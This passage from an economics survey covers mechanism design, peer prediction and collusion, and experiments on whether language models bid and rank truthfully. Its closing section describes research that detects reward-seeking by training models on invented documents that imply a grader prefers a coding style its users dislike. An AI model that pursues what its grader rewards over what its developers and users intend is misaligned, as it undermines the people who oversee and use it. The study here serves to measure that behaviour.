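The experiment doesn't test security cleanly. Of the four mechanisms, only the sequential one has no bad equilibria, provided that the second person always chooses a best reply. But it isn't secure either, because the first person has no dominant strategy. It produced slightly more right outcomes than the direct mechanism, but people were no more honest.

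Showing people each other's tentative reports helped far more than removing bad equilibria or making dominance obvious. It raised the rate of correct outcomes by 25 percentage points over the direct mechanism, even though the final choice had the same rules and equilibria. This estimate comes from only 24 subjects in two sessions. The step-by-step sessions also took place almost four years after the others, so Brown and colleagues may have drawn on a somewhat different group of students.

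### Equilibria that imperfect players can approach

The rarity of bad equilibria in the pivotal experiment is easier to understand if people make mistakes less often when the mistakes cost more, which is the idea behind Velez and Brown's plausible equilibria. To state it precisely, let $\sigma_i(m)$ be the probability that agent $i$ sends message $m$, and let $U_i(m)$ be the expected utility of sending it, given how the others behave. Velez and Brown call behaviour payoff-monotone if, for any two messages $m$ and $m'$,

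$$\sigma_i(m) \ge \sigma_i(m') \quad \text{exactly when} \quad U_i(m) \ge U_i(m').$$

An equilibrium is plausible, or approximate payoff-monotone in their terms, if behaviour of this kind can come arbitrarily close to it.

The definition excludes the equilibrium in which two owners who want to swap houses never do. Suppose each would gain 1 from the swap, and the second owner asks for the first's house with probability $b$, which is above zero. Asking for the second's house then gives the first owner $b$ on average, while asking for their own gives nothing. So the first owner asks to swap more than half the time, and by the same argument, so does the second. Behaviour can therefore approach the equilibrium in which both always ask to swap, but not the one in which neither ever does.

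Under any strategy-proof rule, agents in a plausible equilibrium are honest at least as often as they would be if they reported at random. With 25 possible reports, that is at least 4 percent of the time. Every agent therefore faces some honest reports, so a lie that does worse than the truth against honest reports can't be a best reply.

This argument rules out all 165 of the pivotal mechanism's equilibria without a project. In each of them, the opponent reports −8 or less. If the supporter sometimes plays the dominant reports of 7 and 8, the opponent's report sometimes blocks the project and makes him lose at least 14 points, and it never earns him more than honesty does. The equilibria with wrong payments remain because the opponent can change what the supporter pays without affecting his own payoff.

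Whether a lie like this one is risky depends on what the liar knows about the others. Suppose bids in the second-price auction must be whole numbers and Bob, who values the object at 6, knows that Ann values it at 10. He can bid 9 without risk. But if he thinks her value might be 7, any bid above 6 risks winning at a loss, and if he thinks it might be 5, any bid below 6 risks missing a profit. Velez and Brown show that every plausible equilibrium gives the right outcome if each bidder thinks the highest rival value might be one unit above their own and might also be one unit below.

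A weaker condition is necessary. If an agent has a lie that changes the outcome when the others report their true types, that lie must leave the agent worse off than telling the truth for some honest reports that the agent considers possible. If even one agent has a lie that violates this condition, there is a plausible equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

Lies by several agents can also do harm in combination when no single lie does. Suppose Ann values the object at 10 and two rivals value it at 5, and the rivals know that her value is either 10 or 6. In one plausible equilibrium, each rival bids 4 half the time. The price doesn't fall if only one rival bids 4, but it falls to 4 if both do.

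To see whether information matters as the theory suggests, Velez and Brown re-examine data from an experiment that Andreoni, Che and Kim published in 2007. Subjects bid with the same sets of values under two conditions, each with 300 auctions and 1,200 bids.

| | Bidders know only their own value | Bidders know all values |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to true value | 68% | 51% |
| Auctions with the right price | 67% | 37% |
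| Average price | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Average second-highest value | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Winner's value as a share of the highest value | 98% | 95% |

When bidders know only their own values, any false bid might reduce their payoff, and the average price is almost exactly what truthful bidding would produce. When they know all the values, losing bidders can safely raise the price, and many do. The object still nearly always goes to someone who values it highly. This fits the theory, since the auction has no plausible equilibrium that gives the object to the wrong bidder.

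The theory doesn't explain why prices rise rather than fall. A loser who cares only about his own payoff has no reason to prefer a bid above his value to one below it. Andreoni, Che and Kim attribute the overbidding to spite, and spiteful bidders would also push prices higher when they know how high they can safely bid. The data therefore support the prediction that information matters, but can't show that it matters because some mistakes leave a bidder's payoff unchanged.

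### Agents who only reduce regret

Agents may also learn from experience without predicting what others will do. In regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell analysed in 2000, an agent looks back at every round in which it sent its current message and works out how much more it would have earned by sending each alternative instead. The greater this regret, the more likely the agent is to switch to that alternative.

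If everyone follows this procedure, the overall record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a lottery over lists of messages, with one message for each agent. If a mediator drew a list and privately told each agent which message to send, no agent could gain by disobeying while the others obeyed. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so regret matching doesn't solve the problem of the second-price auction. If Ann keeps bidding 0 and Bob keeps bidding 20, neither has any regret, so neither ever changes their bid.

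In *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025) design a mechanism in which every correlated equilibrium gives the right outcome. If the agents use regret matching, the share of rounds with a wrong outcome shrinks towards zero.

For example, suppose a seller whose cost is 7 meets a buyer who values the good at either 6 or 10. Both know the value, but the designer doesn't. She wants a sale at a price of 8 if the value is 10, and no sale if it is 6. The mechanism works as follows:

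1. Each trader reports everyone's type twice. The first report serves to test claims, and the second serves as a claim.
2. The designer randomly picks one trader's claim and one trader to test it, who may be the same person.
3. If the tester's report of their own type doesn't challenge the claim, the designer carries out what the claim calls for.
4. If it does, she usually carries out an alternative that the tester would prefer only if the claim were false. Occasionally she uses a lottery that gives every trader a strict reason to have reported their own type honestly.
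5. A trader whose claim someone else challenges pays a fine larger than anything they could gain from a different outcome.

Suppose the buyer's value is 6 but the seller claims it is 10. A buyer with a value of 10 would rather buy at 8 than cancel the sale, but this buyer would lose 2 by buying. Her honest report of 6 therefore cancels the sale, and the seller pays the fine. Further fines apply to traders whose own two reports conflict.

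In equilibrium, nobody makes a false claim that matters, so nobody pays a fine. The mechanism also suits naive agents, because if everyone else is honest, any lie that would lead to the wrong outcome brings a fine.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a designer can achieve this for a social choice function exactly when the function satisfies Maskin monotonicity. This condition requires that whenever two lists of types call for different outcomes, there is an alternative that some agent likes no better than the first list's outcome if the first list is true, but strictly better if the second list is true. In the example, the alternative that exposes a false claim of 10 is cancelling the sale, and the one that exposes a false claim of 6 is a sale at 8.

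The theorem assumes that the agents know each other's types and that the designer can fine them. But agents who use regret matching only need to see how well each message would have done. In simulations of trade between a buyer and a seller, such agents reached the right outcomes without knowing each other's preferences. People may need more rounds than an experiment allows, and they may have trouble with a mechanism that requires two reports about everyone. Unlike a secure mechanism, this one also has no dominant strategy for an agent who wants to avoid learning by trial and error.

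### Why subjects misreport

Confusion about the rules explains a good deal of misreporting. Saijo and Yamato describe Kawagoe and Mori's experiment on the pivotal mechanism, in which fewer than 20 percent of subjects reported truthfully when they knew only the rules. When subjects also had payoff tables, nearly half played the dominant strategy. The tables didn't change the incentives or the equilibria, so the subjects who became truthful must have had trouble seeing what their reports would earn them.

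In the sequential uniform mechanism, the second person knows the other's final report and can see what every possible reply would earn, which helps to separate confusion from indifference. Honesty is always a best reply, and 37 percent of replies were honest, 49 percent were lies that earned just as much, and about 14 percent were mistakes that reduced earnings. In the direct mechanism, where subjects had to guess the other's report, 29 percent of reports reduced earnings. So about half of the misreports that reduced earnings seem to come from having to guess, while most of the second person's lies come from indifference.

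These choices are also evidence against partial honesty, the assumption that agents lie only if it benefits them. Partially honest people in the second position would have told the truth every time. But subjects weren't completely indifferent to the truth. In a statistical model that Brown and colleagues fitted to the choices, the second person was about five times as likely to report honestly as to make any particular false report that earned the same amount.

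Feedback may have increased honesty by making fewer lies seem as good as the truth. The other person's tentative report kept changing, so in 73 percent of cases the truth was the only report that did best against everything the subject had seen. In the sequential mechanism, where the second person saw a single fixed report, this was true in only 13 percent of cases. A designer who wants honest reports from indifferent people may therefore do better to show them several reports the others might make than the exact reports the others have made.

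Subjects deliberately playing a bad equilibrium are harder to find. Opponents in the pivotal mechanism had a strong reason to try, since they could earn 84 extra points, but only one pair in 180 reached such an equilibrium. However, the subjects didn't know each other's payoffs, couldn't talk and never met the same person twice. Partners who knew each other's payoffs and played together repeatedly would have a better chance of settling on one.

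Overbidding looks more deliberate in auctions where everyone knows all the values. In Andreoni, Che and Kim's experiment, the gap between the price and the second-highest value in these auctions averaged 17.4 percent of that value over the whole experiment and was still 15.1 percent in the last ten rounds. When bidders knew only their own values, the gap averaged 6.1 percent over the whole experiment and 1.0 percent in the last ten rounds. If confusion were the main cause, practice should have reduced the gap substantially in both conditions.

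The 60 pairs who got the pivotal project without both playing dominant strategies are harder to classify. An opponent who reports −3 instead of −6 loses nothing if the supporter is honest. He may have misread the table, picked at random among equally good numbers or copied a choice that worked in the previous round. An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying the other person's report without warning. Someone who understands that honesty is dominant could then switch to honest reports and keep making them, while someone who has only learned which numbers usually work would keep making mistakes that lower their payoff.

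## Reports that cannot be checked against the truth

So far, agents have reported what they want, and each has cared about the outcome. A designer may instead want to know what agents have seen or believe, such as whether guests enjoyed their stay at a hotel. A guest who has gone home has little stake in the hotel's rating, so the designer has to pay for her answer. A flat fee doesn't help, because it is the same for a careless answer as for a careful one.

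### Paying for honest forecasts

If the truth comes out later, the designer can pay for accuracy. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that a forecast gives to outcome $s$, and let $S(s,q)$ be the payment for forecast $q$ when $s$ happens. The payment is a proper scoring rule if someone who believes $p$ can't expect to earn more by announcing anything else:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,S(s,p) \;\ge\; \sum_s p(s)\,S(s,q) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

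A scoring rule is strictly proper if every dishonest forecast earns less on average than the honest one. One strictly proper rule, the Brier score, pays $S(s,q) = 2q(s) - \sum_t q(t)^2$ when the forecast is $q$ and the outcome is $s$. Here is what it pays a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 80 percent.

| Forecast of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Average payment |
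|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |

### Another agent's report in place of the truth

Often the truth is never observed, so *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes scoring each agent against another agent's report, a method called peer prediction. Each agent reports only what it observed. The designer works out how an honest agent with that observation would forecast the other agent's report, and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

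Suppose five hotels in six are well run. A guest has an 80 percent chance of a good stay at a well-run hotel and always has a bad stay at any other. A guest who had a good stay knows that the hotel is well run, so she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that another guest had a good stay. A guest who had a bad stay thinks the hotel is equally likely to be well or badly run, so she puts that chance at 40 percent. The designer therefore treats a report of "good" as a forecast of 80 percent and a report of "bad" as a forecast of 40 percent, and uses the Brier score to set the payments.

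| Guest's report | Other guest reports good | Other guest reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Bad | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If the other guest is honest, a guest who had a good stay earns 0.68 on average by saying so and 0.36 by lying. After a bad stay, she earns 0.52 by being honest and 0.20 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and a naive guest has a clear reason to tell the truth, since lying lowers her average earnings by 0.32 in both cases.

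But a strategic guest who expects the other to say "good" whatever happened should say "good" too, since this earns 0.92 instead of 0.28. If both always say "good", neither gains by changing. The same is true if both always say "bad", which earns each of them 0.68. These equilibria are uninformative because the reports don't depend on the stays. In either one, the guests earn more than they would from honesty, which earns 0.63 on average.

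These equilibria are also harder to remove than the bad ones in the second-price auction. In the auction, each bidder could return to the truth without losing anything, but a guest who honestly reports a bad stay while everyone else says "good" loses 0.64. Partially honest guests, who lie only when it benefits them, would therefore say "good" too. Velez and Brown's standard of plausibility doesn't rule these equilibria out either, because people who make mistakes less often when the losses are larger can still settle into an equilibrium in which every departure brings a loss.

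A different scoring rule wouldn't solve the problem. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain why any scheme that compares a yes-or-no report with just one other report has uninformative equilibria. A good stay makes a good report from the other guest more likely. To make honesty best after both kinds of stay, the designer must pay more for "good" than for "bad" when the other guest says "good", and more for "bad" than for "good" when the other guest says "bad". But then, if the other guest always gives the same answer, a guest earns more by matching it, whatever their own stay was like. In every such scheme, guests earn more in at least one of the unanimous equilibria than they do by reporting honestly.

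The designer must also know the 80 and 40 percent figures to set the payments. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement with a mechanism that estimates such figures over many rounds and adjusts the payments accordingly. Honest reporting then remains an equilibrium with high probability, as long as agents care only about their payment in the current round.

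### Comparing four reports

Jurca and Faltings try to remove the reward for unanimity by comparing more reports. In their example, 80 percent of plumbers are good and satisfy 90 percent of their customers, while bad plumbers satisfy 15 percent. Four customers of the same plumber each file a positive or negative report. The table shows how many of the other three a customer expects to be satisfied.

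| Customer's own experience | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 41.8% | 23.0% | 11.7% | 23.6% |
| Good | 2.6% | 3.9% | 23.6% | 70.0% |

The cheapest way to make honesty an equilibrium is to pay only for unanimous reports, but this also rewards customers who collude to submit the same report. Jurca and Faltings instead pay a customer mainly when exactly two of the other three agree with her, as in the payments below.

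| Customer's report | No other positive report | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | $0.01 | $15 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | $5 | $0.01 |

If the others are honest, a customer expects $1.18 for honestly reporting a good experience and $3.45 for a bad one. Lying earns less than $0.60 in either case. In the two other equilibria without randomised reports, everyone always says "positive" or everyone always says "negative". Each of these pays a cent, while honesty pays $1.75 on average, so customers who can discuss which equilibrium to play should choose honesty.

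The designer can go further and pay the cent to a customer who contradicts three unanimous reports, instead of one who agrees with them. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which all the customers use the same strategy, but they may agree to use different ones. If three customers always report negative and the fourth always reports positive, the three earn $15 each, the fourth earns a cent, and none of them can earn more by changing strategy alone.

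Jurca and Faltings prove that no payments can rule out every equilibrium of this kind. If honesty is an equilibrium, there is some number $m$ of positive reports from the others at which "positive" pays more than "negative". Suppose $m+1$ agents always report positive and the rest always report negative. None of the $m+1$ wants to switch. If one of the rest does, it switches, and the same argument applies with one more agent reporting positive. The process ends in an equilibrium, at the latest when everyone reports positive.

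Collusion is harder when some agents report honestly. Jurca and Faltings give a different set of payments for the four customers, for the case where two of them may collude and the other two are honest. Each colluder then expects to earn $1 more by being honest than by lying, whatever the other colluder does. But if more than half of the agents may collude, no payments can make honesty best for each colluder whatever the other colluders report. In simulations with 5,000 random problems, protecting against collusion cost little as long as fewer than a third of the agents colluded.

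They also claim, wrongly, that a single honest customer is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium for the other three under the scheme that pays a cent for unanimity. If the three always report negative, each earns $15 whenever the honest customer is satisfied, and would earn nothing by switching to positive. Jurca and Faltings had ruled this profile out because the honest customer would want to change her report, but here she reports honestly regardless of the payments.

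### Asking agents to predict the answers

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Respondents also earn a reward for accurate predictions.

Suppose many honest guests review one hotel, and each predicts what percentage of guests will say "good". If the hotel is well run, 80 percent say "good". Those guests predict 80 percent and the rest predict 40 percent, so the average prediction is 72 percent and "good" is more common than predicted. If the hotel is badly run, everyone says "bad", although they predicted that only 60 percent would.

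A guest who had a bad stay thinks these cases are equally likely. If she says "bad", her answer will be either slightly less common than predicted (20 percent instead of 28) or much more common (100 percent instead of 60). If she says "good", it will be either slightly more common than predicted or almost absent. She should therefore say "bad". Prelec proves that honesty maximises a respondent's expected score even if she believes most people disagree with her.

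The designer no longer needs to know the guests' beliefs, although the guests must start with the same ones. The guests also no longer have a reason to coordinate on one answer, because if everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and earns no bonus. But Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, points out that the method assumes infinitely many respondents. Later versions work with fewer but still require predictions.

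### Asking several similar questions

Kong avoids predictions by asking each agent several similar questions. Suppose two guests have each stayed at the same four hotels. The designer divides the hotels into two pairs and gives each pair a score:

1. The score is 1 if both guests rated one hotel good and the other bad, and agree on which was good.
2. It is −1 if both rated one good and the other bad, but disagree on which.
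3. It is 0 if either guest gave both hotels the same rating.

Each guest's payment is the product of the two scores. With more hotels, the designer divides them into two groups and counts how often each combination of ratings occurs in each group. If $M_{gb}$ is the number of hotels that the first guest rated good and the second rated bad, and so on, a group's score is the determinant

$$M_{gg}M_{bb} - M_{gb}M_{bg}.$$

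Suppose a guest says "good" with probability $a$ after a good stay and $b$ after a bad one. Compared with honest reporting, this multiplies the average score of each group by $a-b$. Because the two groups are independent, it multiplies her average payment by $(a-b)^2$, which is never more than 1. For example, a guest who randomly calls half of her bad stays good has $a=1$ and $b=\tfrac12$, so she earns on average a quarter as much as she would by reporting honestly. This holds whatever strategy the other guest uses, so honesty is a dominant strategy as long as each guest applies one strategy separately to every hotel.

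If one guest always gives the same rating, so that $a=b$, both guests earn zero on average whatever the other does. Both guests doing this is therefore still an equilibrium. A guest can also reverse every rating, with $a=0$ and $b=1$, and earn as much as by being honest. Han and colleagues note that no mechanism that works without knowledge of the agents' beliefs can prevent such relabelling.

With $C$ possible answers, Kong's mechanism needs at least $2C$ questions. For yes-or-no questions, *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) proves that three questions are too few for any non-trivial payment with these guarantees. With four or five questions, the only option is Kong's determinant measure or a rescaled version of it. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the lower bound of $2C$ questions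 to any number of possible answers. It also shows that if one agent gives star ratings from one to five while the other answers yes or no, the first agent's average payment must always be zero.

These guarantees assume that agents treat each question separately, which they may not do if they see all the questions first. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows that honesty is then still an equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose two guests always have the same experience, and good and bad stays are equally likely. Each earns ¼ on average if both are honest, but 1 if they agree to report good, bad, good, bad whatever happened. A guest who expects the other to follow this pattern earns more by copying it, since honesty would earn zero on average.

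Honesty may not even be an equilibrium when there are more kinds of experience than possible reports. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives an example that translates into a guest having one wonderful stay, two terrible ones and a last one just below average. If she honestly rates them good, bad, bad, bad, she earns nothing because the last two ratings are the same. She does better to rate the last stay good, which gives her a chance of being paid.

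### Groups of limited size

Even when no individual gains by misreporting, a group might. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a group must be to profit under peer prediction. As before, a group profits if at least one member gains and none loses while outsiders report truthfully.

Their numerical example uses the same probabilities as the hotel example. Suppose there are 100 guests, and the designer pays each the average of her scores against the other 99. A group agrees that its members will all say "good". Compared with honesty, a member gains 0.293 on average from each comparison with another member and loses 0.107 from each comparison with an outsider. In a group of 28, she has 27 fellow members and 72 outsiders, so in total she gains 7.92 and loses 7.68. In a group of 27, the losses are larger than the gains.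 Han, Tao and colleagues prove that no other joint strategy helps a group of 27 or fewer either. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, raises the size of the largest group that cannot gain to 28.

A more cautious group might require that no member expect to lose after learning how her own stay went. A member who says "good" after a bad stay gains 0.40 from each fellow member but loses 0.32 on each outsider, so with 44 fellow members and 55 outsiders she breaks even. Members who had good stays still gain, so 45 is the smallest group that can profit under this requirement.

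In both calculations, the group agrees on its strategy before the stays, and its members don't tell each other how their stays went. If they compare experiences before reporting, even two guests can gain by lying. Suppose one had a good stay and the other a bad one. The guest who had the bad stay now knows that the hotel is well run, so she expects 80 percent of the others to say "good". Against each of them, she earns 0.68 on average by saying "good" and 0.36 by honestly saying "bad". Her lie also raises the other guest's payment.

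Jurca and Faltings prove a more extreme version of this result. If an agent knows all the reports that the designer will compare with hers, no payments can give her a strict reason to be honest. Her payment then depends only on what she reports, so the best report is the same whatever she saw.

But the designer can still influence the group's reports if there is at least one report the group doesn't know. Suppose one person controls every account but one, which belongs to an honest stranger. The designer can treat the number of positive reports from the controlled accounts as a forecast of the stranger's report, and set those accounts' total payment with a proper scoring rule. The controller then does best to report the true number of good experiences, though Jurca and Faltings find that this scheme can be very expensive.

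With numerical reports, the loss from collusion can shrink gradually as the colluding group grows, as it does in the sensor network studied in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026). There, a group whose members all inflate their readings by the same amount is penalized unless it includes every sensor.

### Why none of this is secure implementation

Secure implementation requires a mechanism to have a dominant strategy that gives the right outcome and to have no bad equilibria. No payments based only on reports can achieve this when agents care only about money. Honesty is dominant, in the sense used for auctions and votes, only if it is a best reply to every possible list of reports by the others. But for any given list, the payment a guest gets for each report is the same whether her stay was good or bad. Honesty can therefore be a best reply in both cases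 only if "good" and "bad" pay the same, and then lying is always a best reply too.

This is also why passing the naive check no longer guarantees strategy-proofness. A bidder's type changes how much she likes each outcome, but a guest's experience only changes what she expects the other guests to say. If they lie, her experience may give her no information about their reports.

Kong's mechanism comes close to meeting the first requirement of secure implementation, since honesty is best against any strategy that treats each question separately. It fails the second because it still has uninformative equilibria. These depend on ties, as in the second-price auction, so a guest who is the only one to switch back to honest answers does no worse. The mechanism also fails a weaker test, which requires all dominant strategies to lead to the right outcome, because reversing every answer is also dominant.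 The auction passes this test.

Jurca and Faltings's payments for two colluders among four customers resemble Nishizaki's k-secure implementation with two strategic agents. As long as the other two customers are honest, each colluder's only best strategy is honesty, so honesty is also the colluders' only equilibrium. Under Nishizaki's definition, the other two would have a dominant strategy of their own, but under Jurca and Faltings's payments they must be honest for some other reason, or at least expect everyone else to be honest.

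The thresholds that Han, Tao and colleagues calculate are closer to one part of coalitional secure implementation, the requirement that no group gain by leaving the honest profile. They apply only to groups up to a certain size and don't require honesty to be dominant. They also don't cover other equilibria. In the hotel example, no group of 27 guests can gain by abandoning honest reports, but if all 100 guests expect each other to say "good", none of them has a reason to report a bad stay.

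## Whether language models report naively or strategically

People have begun to let language models bid, negotiate and apply for places on their behalf, so a designer may receive many of her reports from software. If a model reports its type truthfully, there are three possible explanations:

1. Training made it honest. It reports the truth without checking whether a lie would pay, like the sincere families in Boston.
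2. It looked for a lie that would pay if everyone else were honest, and found none. A naive agent does this, but a search can also fail because the model overlooks a profitable lie.
3. It computed its best reply to the reports it expected from the others, as a strategic agent does, and the best reply was the truth.

All three lead to the same report under a strategy-proof rule, because no agent can gain by lying. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a rule that sometimes rewards lying, such as the Boston mechanism. In the earlier example, Hana gains by ranking Ash first even if everyone else is honest, while Lena gains by ranking Birch first only if Hana lies. Suppose the experimenter puts a model in each student's place and tells it everyone's true preferences and priorities.

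| Explanation | In Hana's place | In Lena's place |
|---|---|---|
| Honest by training | Truth | Truth |
| Searches for a lie that pays against honest reports | Lie, unless it overlooks it | Truth |
| Computes a best reply | Lie if it expects Lena to be honest | Lie if it expects Hana to lie |

If a model in Hana's place tells the truth, the experimenter can give it more time to reason to find out why. A model that had overlooked the option of lying may now notice it, while one that is honest by training will still tell the truth. None of the studies below includes this whole test, but several include parts of it.

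### Models that make mistakes

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four models from 2024 and 2025, which they chose because these models understood the tasks but still made errors. In the auctions, three bidders each knew only their own value, which was between $0 and $49. In the school markets, four students applied to four schools under deferred acceptance. The table shows results from 150 sealed bids and about 50 school markets per model, and from a rising-price version of the auction.

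| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed second-price | Average bid minus value, rising price | Pairs of schools ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 | 3% |

The models mostly bid too little, whereas people mostly bid too much. As with people, the obviously strategy-proof version of the auction brought bids closer to true values. Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler version of deferred acceptance in which students answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Claude made 16 errors in 194 decisions, Gemma made 3 in 210, and the other two models made none. These errors are counted per decision rather than per pair in a ranking, so they don't show whether the simpler version reduced errors.

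The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and their bids nearly always matched the plans. The most common plan in the sealed auction was to bid just below the true value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66 percent of cases when winners paid the highest bid, 68 percent when they paid the second-highest and 60 percent when they paid the third-highest. It seems to have applied a rule of thumb without checking whether it suited the payment rule.

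Even a limited search would have exposed the mistake. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) proves that a bidder in a second-price auction can find the truthful bid by comparing only neighbouring bids. Suppose a bidder with a value of 34 bids 30. Raising the bid to 31 makes a difference only if the highest rival bid is exactly 30, in which case the bidder wins an item worth 34 and pays 30. By the same reasoning, the bidder can gain from each further step up to 34 but from none beyond it.

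Prompts that asked models to think about other participants generally increased errors. When Zhu and colleagues asked bidders what the others would do, the average absolute error rose from $3.16 to $3.93. Asking what the others expected of the bidder raised it to $3.87, though this increase could be due to chance. Under deferred acceptance, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 4.2 percent to 5.1 percent with the first kind of prompt and to 9.1 percent with the second, which raised Gemma's share from 2.6 to 14.3 percent.

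A model that reliably computed best replies would have bid truthfully regardless of these prompts, because truthful bidding is a best reply whatever the others do. The prompts seem to have encouraged models to outguess rivals, although guessing has no value in this game. But one prompt about beliefs helped, and the average error fell to $2.13. It told bidders that everyone was rational and knew the others were rational, and asked if there was a strategy they would all converge on.

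Explaining why honesty is safe also helped. When a prompt told bidders that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Telling students that a rejection only redirects their application cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. The effects of the auction prompts are less certain than those of the rising price, because several lost statistical significance when Zhu and colleagues treated each of the four models as a single observation.

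Bids improved after the safety explanation in the auction, but none of the 600 plans written afterward repeated the explanation's point. A model's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence about which of the three explanations is right. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) finds a related problem in auctions where winners pay their own bids. Small reasoning models sometimes submit a different bid from the one their written reasoning ranked best, so even when a model's search succeeds, the model may not report what it found.

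### Stronger models

Stronger models play the dominant strategy much more often. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the second-price auction, and their average error was about 3 cents. Many of their plans, including 55 percent of GPT-5's, contained a proof that truthful bidding is dominant.

Some of this success depended on familiar wording. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the rules to say that the highest bid by any other player sets a "price to win", which the winner pays. This describes the same auction, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 plans, most of them under the new wording, Claude Sonnet 5 derived the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. It may have bid truthfully under the usual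 wording because it recognised a textbook auction and recalled the answer.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, test trained honesty better because they ran the same models in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid and honest bidders earn nothing. With three bidders and evenly distributed values, everyone bids two-thirds of their value in equilibrium. The table shows the average distance from the theoretical bid as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are reconstructions from published summaries.

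| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| Humans | 24.8% | 5.6% |

GPT-5-mini bid two-thirds of its value when that was best and its full value when honesty was dominant, so its honest bids didn't come from a general habit of honesty. But this doesn't reveal whether it is naive or strategic. If both rivals bid honestly, a bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ wins with probability $(b/49)^2$ and earns, on average,

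$$(v-b)\left(\frac{b}{49}\right)^2,$$

which is largest at $b = 2v/3$. A naive bidder would therefore bid two-thirds of her value too.

A simpler interface can also fail with a strong model. In the rising-price auctions, GPT-5-mini gave its dominant strategy instead of answering at each price, so Shah and colleagues got no usable bids from it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that truthfulness in a strategy-proof sealed-bid auction depends on the model.

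### Matching rules that reward lying

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared strategy-proof matching rules with rules that sometimes reward lying. They used GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each market, five applicants competed for five places, and every applicant knew everyone's preferences. They ran 100 markets for each combination of rule, model, preferences and scenario.

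When applicants chose in a random order, the models reported truthfully 99 to 100 percent of the time. Under deferred acceptance, they averaged 95 percent on two sets of preferences from an earlier experiment, in which people were truthful about 55 percent of the time. Under the Boston mechanism, the models often lied, and those that lied usually got a place at least as good as the one they would have got if everyone had been honest.

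These models responded to the rules, so their honesty depends on the incentives. But Hoshino and colleagues don't separate lies that would help an applicant even if the others were honest from lies that help only because others are lying. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a model in Lena's place would protect itself.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance is a variant of deferred acceptance that gives applicants better places overall but sometimes rewards lying. Under it, 87 percent of reports were truthful in the same two sets of preferences, both of which allowed profitable lies. The most plausible explanation for some of this honesty is that models looked for a profitable lie and failed to find one, since many of the lies they told left them worse off.

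Strategy-proofness didn't guarantee honesty either. Under top trading cycles, Gemini's truth-telling rate was mostly between 70 and 90 percent. Across all the rules, truth-telling was about four percentage points lower when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the incentives were the same. In some of the job markets, top trading cycles produced an efficient result less than half the time.

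Some models named the mechanism or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts had mentioned neither. Like Claude Sonnet 5's mistakes, this suggests that models rely partly on training data about well-known mechanisms. Their truthful reporting under those mechanisms may not carry over to a new one.

### What a model believes its grader rewards

In these experiments, models were told what they would earn, but a model may pursue something other than those earnings. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

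Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate naive from strategic models by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents imply that the grader prefers a particular coding style, while users or the company's leadership prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses the style more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference.

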